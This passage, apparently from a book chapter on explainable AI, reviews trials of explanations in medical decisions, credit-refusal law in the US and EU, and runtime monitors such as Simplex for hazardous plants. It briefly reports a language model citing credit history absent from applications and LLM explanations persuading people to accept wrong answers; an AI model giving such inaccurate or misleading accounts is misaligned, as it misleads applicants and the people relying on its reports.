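In most trials from 2025 and 2026, a model's predictions helped professionals but explanations added little on average. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten British clinicians to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with the model's estimates. The error was 14.3 days when they also saw explanations, which compared each image with parts of the model's training images, but this further drop could easily be due to chance. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had used its estimates unchanged.

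The averages hide large differences between the clinicians. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. No characteristic the researchers knew in advance, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit, although ten people are too few to rule out a link. Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who had improved.

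*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations using similar cases as examples seemed to make a model's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on its wrong recommendations.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a larger study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was again too small to distinguish from chance.

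Some studies do find a benefit. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, had no effect in six and made it worse in two. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. That review associates good results with explanations that are relevant and fit the way clinicians reason. It links overreliance to very reassuring explanations and to time pressure, which a busy loan officer would also face.

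### Explanations written by language models

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American doctors gained little from access to a language model's knowledge, even though language models can explain their answers in ordinary words. Doctors who could use the model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who couldn't scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial with GPT-4 found a modest improvement, and that other studies suggest larger gains when doctors are also trained to use AI.

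A language model can also write a fluent explanation of a wrong answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates a language model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves. They earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. The table shows the share of answers they accepted.

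| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures for one-sided arguments fit this conclusion, since people shown these arguments accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. The figures for full reasoning don't fit it, because people who read the reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. The reasoning therefore seems to have helped them.

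Arguments on both sides protected people best from wrong answers. But each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so the gap between 54% and 47% is about seven judgements and could be due to chance.

Participants' ratings of how helpful an explanation was were a poor guide to whether they judged the answer correctly. They called the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct, compared with 67% when they didn't find it helpful.

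*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations led people to rely more on language models, even when the answer was wrong. People who had links to sources relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones. If Ana's bank used an agent to read payslips, the agent could link every figure it entered to the page it came from. An officer could then check each figure in seconds without judging the agent's reasoning.

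In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people tended to trust flawed reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion. Of the errors inserted into the reasoning, they were worst at detecting omissions. A refusal letter that mentions Ana's debts but leaves out her postcode contains an omission of this kind.

### From the laboratory to the bank

Researchers usually make the AI wrong far more often than a bank would tolerate, because otherwise they would have few mistakes to observe. So how often people accept wrong advice in these experiments doesn't carry over directly to a loan office. When errors are rare, people may be less likely to notice each one, but there are fewer to do harm.

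Participants also risk very little. The people in the first apartment experiment got $2.50 however well they did. A loan officer could lose his job over bad decisions, which might make him more careful. Or he might go along with the network because, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared, his superiors would blame him only for wrongly overruling it.

There is less evidence from real workplaces. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports on a field experiment at a public employment agency in Europe. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors there used a boosted-tree model to assess people registered as unemployed, and some counsellors also saw SHAP explanations. The researchers found that counsellors became more confident when an explanation matched what they already believed. They consider this extra confidence unwarranted and warn that it can lead to biased decisions.

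A trial of a medical chatbot was more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't, and found them nearly indistinguishable. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

A bank could test how explanations affect its own officers by slipping files with known errors into their ordinary work, giving explanations to only some officers, and counting how many errors each group catches. These experiments involve people who receive advice from an AI, so it would take a different test to show whether an explanation would help Ana challenge a decision about herself.

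### What people say they want

People may want to understand a system even if that doesn't help them catch its errors. For *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger, Luo and colleagues asked 2,475 people in seven studies how much this matters to them. On a scale from 1 to 5, representative samples of people in the United States and Britain rated the importance of being able to understand an AI at 3.7 on average, even if it performed accurately. In an earlier sample, parole decisions got some of the highest ratings and organising pictures got the lowest.

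Nussberger and colleagues then varied the circumstances of five decisions, including who gets a vaccine and who gets a job. Raising the stakes increased the importance of an explanation by 0.85 points, and making the vaccine or job scarce increased it by 0.49 points.

But when people had to choose between accuracy and explanations, they leaned towards accuracy. They did so most when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same conditions that had made them value explanations more. However, in a representative sample of 1,344 Americans, each of whom saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, high stakes shifted preferences by only 0.06 standard deviations and scarcity by 0.03. In a further experiment whose instructions didn't mention that stakes and scarcity could vary, scarcity had no detectable effect.

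The slider people used to make the choice probably also favoured accuracy. It ran from an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". A system that is not at all accurate is of little use, even to people who understand it well. The researchers add that their definition of accuracy mentioned mistakes, which may have made people value accuracy more.

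In 2025, Hunsicker, König and Langer, psychologists in Germany, offered people a more realistic choice in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*. They asked 468 people, most of them in Britain, to choose one of three systems for an organisation to use. One was fully transparent and 75% accurate, one was partly transparent and 85% accurate, and one was not transparent at all and 95% accurate. Overall, roughly a third of the participants chose each system.

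Participants leaned more towards accuracy over transparency when choosing a system to diagnose eye disease than when choosing one for credit scoring, hiring or criminal justice. Under the researchers' statistical model, about 41% would pick the most accurate system for medicine and 27% for credit if conditions were otherwise identical. The researchers suggest that patients may not expect to understand a diagnosis even when someone explains it. But the system's purpose and the other conditions they varied explained only about 4% of the differences in people's choices. People who were generally inclined to trust automated systems preferred accuracy, and those who liked to explore how technology works preferred transparency.

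Hunsicker and colleagues also described the same performance in two ways, for example as 95% right or 5% wrong. They expected people who read about error rates to be more likely to choose the most accurate system, but the wording did not significantly affect what people chose. However, people who read about accuracy rates trusted the system they had chosen slightly more and thought it more competent, by a little under 0.2 points on a five-point scale. A supplier could therefore make a bank's managers trust a product slightly more by quoting its accuracy rate instead of its error rate.

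The transparent system in this survey was 20 percentage points less accurate than the opaque one. In the benchmark comparisons, a readable additive model came within two points of boosted trees, and neither survey asked people to choose between systems with such a small gap. The participants were also judging hypothetical systems whose decisions did not affect them. Someone who has just been refused a mortgage and wants to know why might choose differently, and so might a bank manager who has to pay for every extra default.

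## Automated lending in practice: reasons for refusal, audits and the law

When an American bank refuses a mortgage application, it must give the applicant its reasons, whichever kind of model it used. This statement of reasons is called an adverse action notice. Lenders usually assemble it from reason codes, short standard phrases such as "length of residence" that their software links to particular factors in the model. A model may use dozens of factors, but a notice rarely lists more than four, so the bank needs a method for deciding which factors mattered most in the applicant's case.

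### How points become reasons

Explaining a refusal looks easy with a scorecard because every factor has its own points. Suppose the bank's scorecard has five factors and a pass mark of 70, and Ana scores 62.

| Factor | Ana | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Debts compared with income | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| Savings | 6 | 8 | 16 |
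| Time in current work | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| Length of residence | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 62 | 71 | 80 |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the rule on these notices. Its official commentary, in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The bank can list the factors on which Ana scored furthest below people who were at or slightly above the pass mark. She scored 7 points below them on debts and 5 below on time in current work, so a notice with two reasons would list those. Or the bank can compare her with all applicants. She scored 10 points below them on savings and 8 below on debts, so the notice would list savings and debts instead.

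Both notices would be accurate. They differ because people who barely pass also tend to have few savings, so savings do little to distinguish Ana from them. Of the two reasons that changed, she can act only on her savings, since she can't make her business older. So even when anyone can read the model, what Ana learns depends on a choice of comparison group that she never sees.

Neither notice has to show that she was eight points short or how many points she lost on each factor. The commentary doesn't require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

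### Reasons from an opaque model

A bank that uses a neural network has to work out afterwards how much each factor contributed to a decision, because the network doesn't award points for each one. Suppose the network estimates a typical applicant's risk of default at 2% and Ana's at 7%, and the bank lends only to applicants whose risk is 5% or lower. Ana's heavy debts add 2 percentage points to her risk whatever else is in her file. Her low savings and irregular income would each add nothing on their own, but together they add 3 points, because a person with both may miss payments in a bad month.

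SHAP, the attribution method described earlier, splits those 3 points equally between savings and irregular income. Another method replaces one of Ana's figures at a time with a typical one and reruns the network. If she had typical savings, her irregular income would do no harm, so all 3 points would disappear. They would also disappear if she had a typical income but kept her low savings.

| Factor | Share of the extra risk under SHAP | Fall in risk when the bank replaces this factor alone |
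|---|---|---|
| Debts | 2 | 2 |
| Savings | 1.5 | 3 |
| Irregular income | 1.5 | 3 |

A notice based on SHAP would list debts first. A two-reason notice based on the other method would list savings and irregular income and omit debts. Both calculations are correct. SHAP divides up the whole gap between Ana and a typical applicant, while the other method measures the effect of a single change. SHAP also requires choosing a comparison group, the same choice that changed the scorecard's reasons.

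The commentary allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. Those two start from a separate score for each factor, and a network has no such scores until an attribution method creates them, so it is unclear what the results should resemble. A lender could try several attribution methods and pick the one that produces the least embarrassing reasons, and Ana would not be able to tell.

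### The duty to give reasons

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1970s law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which sets out how lenders must comply. Once Ana's application is complete, the bank has 30 days to tell her its decision. If it refuses her, it can either include the reasons or tell her she may ask for them. In the second case, she has 60 days to ask, and the bank then has 30 days to answer.

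A lender must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. It can't just say that the applicant fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards. It must also disclose a principal reason, such as the commentary's example of "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

Above all, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. One of the language models that Agarwal and colleagues tested cited credit history when the applications contained none, so a bank that sent those reasons would have broken the rule. The rule also conflicts with the proposal discussed earlier that a second program should write a sound argument for each refusal without reporting what the network did, because even an excellent argument of that kind could fail to be a lawful notice.

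When a bank uses both a neural network and a loan officer, its reasons for refusing an applicant must come from whichever one made the decision. If the network rejects Ana, the bank must give the reasons for the network's decision. If she passes the network and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed in her file. If her score is borderline and an officer then refuses her, the bank must draw reasons from both. An officer who only relays the network's decision therefore can't supply reasons of his own.

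The duty may also cover the website that would let Ana try out different figures before applying. A lender that only explains which loans she might qualify for is answering an inquiry. But if it evaluates her information, decides against her and tells her so, it has treated her request as an application and must give her a notice.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the bank uses a credit report. The bank must then disclose the credit score it relied on and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about Ana's credit. These factors explain the score, which is only one part of the bank's decision, so the bank can't give them in place of its own reasons. Ana may receive a list of factors and a list of reasons that don't match, even if both are correct.

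### Two circulars and their withdrawal

In May 2022 the CFPB stated in Circular 2022-03 that using complex algorithms doesn't excuse lenders from the duty to give reasons for refusing credit. As lenders took up machine learning, some people had wondered whether the duty could apply to a model that its own users didn't understand. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) restated the position and added that the duty is the same for "black-box" models and for other technology that lenders may not understand well enough to meet their legal obligations. On this view, a bank that can't identify the reasons for its refusals has to change its model or its methods.

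The 2023 circular dealt mainly with vague reasons. The CFPB publishes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, and some lenders ticked whichever was closest. The circular allowed this only if the reason was accurate. If a model refused someone because of her profession, the CFPB thought "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender believed her profession would limit her future earnings. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably need to give details, such as the type of shop, and not just "purchasing history".

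The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty still applies, because the circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements on lenders, and the regulation they interpreted is still in force. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires specific reasons that accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored, and it makes no exception for complex models.

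The withdrawal matters more for borderline cases. A lender that relied on an applicant's profession but gave "income" as the reason can now argue more easily that this was specific enough, because the CFPB no longer endorses the example that contradicted this. The agency may also be less inclined to pursue such a lender. But state attorneys general can also enforce federal consumer law, and courts can interpret the regulation independently.

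### Discrimination that nobody intended

An adverse action notice concerns one person. Until 2026, Regulation B also gave people a way to challenge patterns across many applicants, known as disparate-impact liability or the "effects test". It worked in three steps:

1. A lending practice that looked neutral could be unlawful if it hit a protected group, such as black applicants, disproportionately hard. Nobody had to prove that the lender intended this.
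2. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need.
3. The defence failed if the lender could reasonably have met that need as well in a way that had a less unequal effect.

The third step suits machine learning unusually well, because a large Rashomon set may contain a model that is just as accurate but treats groups more equally. A claimant who found such a model would have had a strong answer to a bank that defended its own model as accurate.

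The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, removed the effects test, effective 21 July 2026. The agency based this on the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under other laws, such as the Fair Housing Act, and relied heavily on phrases in them about the effects of an action. The CFPB found no such phrase in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The old regulation relied on congressional committee reports, which the agency considered too weak a basis. The agency also worried that lenders afraid of liability might consider race when designing their policies, or avoid useful innovations.

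Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics replied that regulators had read the Act the other way for half a century, and that a 1976 Senate report expressly allowed courts to look at the effects of a lender's practices. Many also argued that the effects test was becoming more important as lenders adopted AI models, because intentional discrimination is hard to prove. Supporters answered that lenders have a strong incentive to lend to anyone who will repay, and that the law still forbids lenders from deliberately using a proxy for race.

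That last point is weakest where nobody chose the proxy. Under the new commentary, quoted in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, neutral criteria are forbidden only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic. Under an intent test, the rejected applicant in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story would have to show more than the pattern in the bank's decisions. The position is less clear if the bank later discovers the proxy and keeps using the model.

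However, the rule changes less for mortgages than it seems to. NCLC points out that the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims about home loans, because the Supreme Court upheld them in 2015, and that many states have similar laws. The rule has more effect on credit cards, car loans and personal loans, especially in states with weak laws. Lenders seem to expect to keep testing their models for unequal effects. Some asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race from other data to check their results.

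Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in Washington. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed the second on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors need different evidence than applicants do. They want to know whether a model works well enough not to endanger the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and two other bank regulators jointly issued *Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. The new guidance discusses how banks should test a model before using it, check that its design makes sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and examine models bought from suppliers.

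The guidance recommends much of what defenders of reliability want, but it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also rescinded a 1997 OCC bulletin on how examiners should review credit-scoring models.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. It covers a neural network that Ana's bank uses to forecast repayment, but not a language-model agent that reads her payslips and enters her income, although an error at that stage could lead to a refusal just as easily. The regulators said they would ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents.

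The duty to give reasons has no such gap. If the network refuses her because of the agent's wrong figure for her income, the bank must still send an accurate notice. The notice might list "income", the factor the network scored, without anyone at the bank knowing that the figure was wrong.

### The Apple Card investigation

Regulators can sometimes determine whether a lending algorithm discriminates when customers can't. In November 2019 the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar gaps. Customer service staff couldn't explain the limits, and many people concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women.

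The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination. Men and women with similar credit records had generally received similar results. Lenders assess people individually, though many couples had assumed that sharing their money made them equally creditworthy to a bank. A woman who has mostly used her husband's accounts may have a much thinner credit record than he has.

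Defenders of opaque systems can fairly cite this case. Many people reasonably suspected bias against women, and an audit of outcomes addressed that suspicion better than an explanation of any single credit limit could have. An explanation might have made matters worse, since a customer who learned that her short credit history had lowered her limit could still have suspected a bias against women in general.

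Yet the audit took over a year and needed a regulator with the power to demand the data. The department also criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. The duty to give reasons did little to help many of these customers, because it mainly covers refusals. A woman who accepts a card with a low limit has received credit, so the bank generally doesn't have to send her a notice. The department compared women with men who had similar credit records, so its finding leaves open whether it is fair to judge a wife by a record that reflects whose name was on the accounts.

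### European rules

European law starts from data protection rather than lending law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. Where such decisions are allowed, the person usually has a right to have a human step in, to give her point of view and to contest the decision.

Credit agencies used to argue that the rules on automated decisions didn't apply to them, since they only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, the German agency whose secret formula OpenSCHUFA's volunteers had tried to work out. A rejected loan applicant had asked SCHUFA how it arrived at her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The Court held that producing a score is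 itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise applicants might be unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the bank wouldn't know how the score was calculated and the agency could claim it hadn't made a decision.

On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled on what such a person can find out. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under the ruling, the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets her understand which of her personal data it used and how. A complicated formula isn't enough, because she couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

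The Court also ruled that a company that calls its method a trade secret must still show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. A judge can therefore examine the weights without any applicant learning how to exploit them. A country can't pass a law that exempts trade secrets from disclosure in every case.

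The European Union's AI Act also regulates the models themselves. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Their developers have to manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can also ask the lender for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

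Ana would gain most from having both the European and American protections. European law gives her a better chance of learning how the bank or agency used her data. The American rule is more definite, because it makes the bank send or offer reasons within 30 days, whether or not she complains.

### Whether the reasons help someone contest a refusal

If the Austrian ruling leads lenders to offer counterfactuals, applicants will often receive statements such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask whether such statements help people contest decisions. They distinguish seeking recourse, where an applicant accepts the refusal and wants advice on getting a better decision next time, from contesting, where she believes the lender made a mistake. The lender may prefer that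 she doesn't find that mistake. Information counts as a basis for contesting only if it shows a serious possibility of error, enough to justify a review but not necessarily enough to overturn the decision.

The same counterfactual is rarely useful both for recourse and for showing discrimination. For recourse, Ana needs to know what she can change, such as her debts, but evidence of discrimination concerns factors that shouldn't have counted, such as race, sex or age, which people usually can't change. A lender that sends only the most practical advice therefore leaves out, perhaps deliberately, the evidence most useful for a complaint.

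Sending more counterfactuals is of limited help. Huang and Grote imagine a black woman whose job application is rejected. She would still have been rejected as a white woman or a black man, but would have got an interview as a white man. Checking race and sex separately would miss this. Three characteristics give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

Their second kind of complaint is that a generally accurate model is wrong about a particular person. In their example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegans often get too little iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so that reasoning doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" gives him something to argue against, but only if he knows enough medicine to see why it is wrong. Ana could argue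 that her debts are less worrying than they look without any such expertise.

Counterfactuals are a poor way to reveal mistakes in the data. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank happens to tell her the ratio she would have needed, she can calculate that she already meets it, but if it mentions something else, the error stays hidden. They conclude that the bank should show her the figures it holds and ask her to confirm them.

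An American notice might do somewhat better than a single counterfactual here. If a clerk had mistyped Ana's income, the error would probably cause one of her largest point losses, so the notice would list "debts compared with income" among its reasons. But Ana knows she has a van loan, so she might accept that reason without suspecting an error. If the bank also had to print the income it had recorded, she would see the mistake at once. This would cost the bank very little and would reveal nothing about the model's weights to people who want to game it.

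Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Ana could then test her suspicions, and the bank couldn't choose the answers for her. The limit is necessary because someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Huang and Grote accept that case workers cost money, that better-off applicants might use what they learn to game the system, and that the proposal may hold machines to a higher standard than people. They don't try to settle how much expense is justified.

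Ana also couldn't use their scheme to ask what would have happened if her race had been different, because credit models don't normally receive an applicant's race. She could learn that a different postcode would have got her the mortgage, and then sue over the unequal effect under the Fair Housing Act. To prove that effect, she would need the bank's data on other applicants. If she had applied for a car loan and had only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to rely on, then under the CFPB's new reading she would also have to show that somebody at the bank intended the unequal effect.

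## Control of power plants and other hazardous equipment

A serious mistake at a chemical plant or nuclear reactor may be impossible to correct, unlike a mistaken loan refusal, which the applicant can challenge using the bank's reasons. People who live nearby depend on the operator to prevent serious mistakes there, so inspectors want evidence, before the plant starts running, that it will stay within safe limits. They care how its controller works mainly because that can be part of the evidence.

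### How engineers make a plant safe

Suppose two liquids react in a heated tank at a chemical plant. The reaction gives off heat and speeds up as the tank gets hotter, so if the temperature rises far enough, the reaction can run out of control and burst the tank.

The operating controller keeps the tank near 170 °C by adjusting a heater and a flow of cooling water. Most plants use a PID controller for this kind of job. It multiplies three quantities by fixed weights and adds the results: the gap between the actual temperature and the target, the total of past gaps, and how fast the gap is changing. An engineer can write the formula on one line and calculate how the controller will respond to a disturbance.

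A separate protection system has only one task, which is to turn off the heater and surround the tank with cold water if its own sensors read 200 °C. Engineers keep its sensors, wiring and software separate from the operating controller's, so that a single fault is unlikely to disable both. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements for nuclear power plants also call for this kind of independence.

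The operator then writes a safety case, a documented argument that the plant is safe enough, which a regulator can check step by step. It lists what could go wrong and which equipment would prevent harm in each case. Part of it is a calculation like this:

accidents per year = times per year the tank reaches 200 °C × chance that the protection system fails when needed

Suppose the protection system fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the tank reaches 200 °C once a year, the operator can expect an accident about once in 10,000 years. If a worse controller lets the tank reach that temperature every week, the operator can expect an accident about once in 190 years. So the operating controller affects safety even when a good protection system backs it up.

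It is hard to show that a learned controller is safe. The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States explain why in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and quickly notice when it malfunctions, but many AI systems give users little information about how inputs lead to outputs. The paper adds that no method exists for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail. Testing can't fill this gap, because a complex system has too many internal states to test and proving that failures are extremely rare would take an impossibly long time. If the system keeps learning in use, earlier tests also go out of date.

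That may be slightly too pessimistic about the first figure in the calculation, because an operator can count how often a controller lets the tank reach 200 °C. By the rule of three, three years without such an event would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that it happens at most once a year. But this would hold only for the tested version under similar conditions, so most of the safety case still has to rest on something other than the learned controller.

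### Runtime assurance

An operator can use an opaque controller and still limit what it can do. In runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor takes over from a complex controller before the plant crosses a safety limit. The best-known design is Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it as a safe way to test new controllers on dangerous systems.

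Simplex combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) notes that engineers certify the fallback and the monitor beforehand. For the tank, the high-performance controller could be a neural network that saves energy, and the fallback could turn off the heater and fully open the cooling valve.

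The monitor must not wait until the tank reaches 200 °C, because cooling takes time to work. Suppose the tank can heat up by at most 0.5 °C a second and the monitor checks it every two seconds. The engineers add up everything that could happen before the temperature stops rising:

| Source of delay or error | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| The sensor reads too low | 1 °C |
| The temperature rises for 2 seconds before the next check | 1 °C |
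| The temperature rises for 8 seconds while the cooling valve opens | 4 °C |
| Heat stored in the heater keeps reaching the liquid | 4 °C |
| Switching margin | 10 °C |

So the monitor has to switch at 190 °C. It then works like this:

1. Every two seconds, the neural network proposes settings for the heater and the valve.
2. If the sensor reads below 190 °C, the monitor passes the settings on unchanged.
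3. If it reads 190 °C or more, the monitor ignores the network and puts the fallback in charge.
4. Once the temperature has stayed below 175 °C for ten minutes, the monitor lets the network take over again.

Without the gap between 175 and 190 °C, control could switch rapidly back and forth between the neural network and the fallback. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the fallback kept control permanently once it took over. Their version can return control to the neural network and retrain it to behave more safely.

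Other designs adjust the network's command instead of replacing it. If the network commands 80% heat when the safe maximum is 60%, the system supplies 60%. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general aim as keeping the system safe while staying as close as possible to the main controller's command.

None of this requires anyone to understand the network. The network might command full heat because of a sensor fault, a flaw in its training or a pattern nobody will ever identify, and the temperature would still peak at or below 200 °C. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds whatever the main controller is, so engineers can change that controller without verifying the monitor again. The tank's operator could retrain the network every week without weakening the guarantee, whereas a bank that retrains its network has to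 check whether the old evidence still applies.

The main controller can even be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an American F-16 fighter passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that a runtime assurance system, which the air force had begun installing less than two years earlier, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to calculate that a crash was coming, without determining why the pilot had stopped flying.

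The guarantee covers only the limit that the engineers wrote down. A network could stay well below 190 °C and still spoil every batch. Lending also has no such limit for the mistakes that matter most to applicants. A monitor could stop a bank's network from approving loans above a certain size, but no instrument can show that refusing Ana a loan was wrong.

### When the guarantee fails

The calculation for the tank assumed that the temperature rises by at most 0.5 °C a second. If deposits build up in the cooling pipes, it might rise by 1 °C a second. The monitor would still switch at 190 °C, but the tank could then reach 205 °C. The protection system would have to act, so the guarantee that the network could never trigger it would be false. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from it. Engineers can plan for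 the faster rise, but the monitor would then have to switch at 185 °C, which leaves the network a smaller temperature range to work in.

The monitor also has to watch the right things. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no limit now, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the system can avoid breaking a limit later. If x(t) is the state at time t and C is the safe set, then

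x(t₀) ∈ C implies x(t) ∈ C for every t ≥ t₀

The tank's safe set depends on more than temperature. The neural network might keep the tank at a perfect 170 °C by using up the plant's reserve of cold water. A monitor that checked only the temperature would detect no problem until the fallback opened the valve and too little water came out.

A monitor that acts on a false reading can itself cause an accident. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a system called MCAS automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when the nose appeared to be too high. MCAS was conventional software with a different purpose from runtime assurance, but like a runtime monitor, it could act against the pilots' commands based on a sensor reading. In 2018 and 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor led it to push the noses of two aircraft down repeatedly, and 346 people died. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so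 the first crew had not been told that it existed.

The fallback has to be safe too, which is easier to ensure for some equipment than for others. The tank's operator can cool the tank and stop. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after it shuts down. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down as designed after the earthquake, but the tsunami cut off the power for cooling and three cores melted.

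*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that engineers don't always need a fallback they have verified in advance. The system always keeps an already checked sequence of commands that would bring an aircraft to safety. It accepts a new command only if it can find and check another such sequence starting from where that command leads. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16s and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the system provably prevented collisions. The proof depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft fly.

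A monitor is harder to build when no simple instrument measures the danger. A thermometer can measure a tank's temperature, but a vehicle may need a neural network just to recognise an obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that learned components often share the same faults, so adding a second network of the same kind may not help. The paper recommends combining different kinds of algorithm or sensor to make it less likely that one weakness affects both.

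### Formal verification and the ACAS Xu networks

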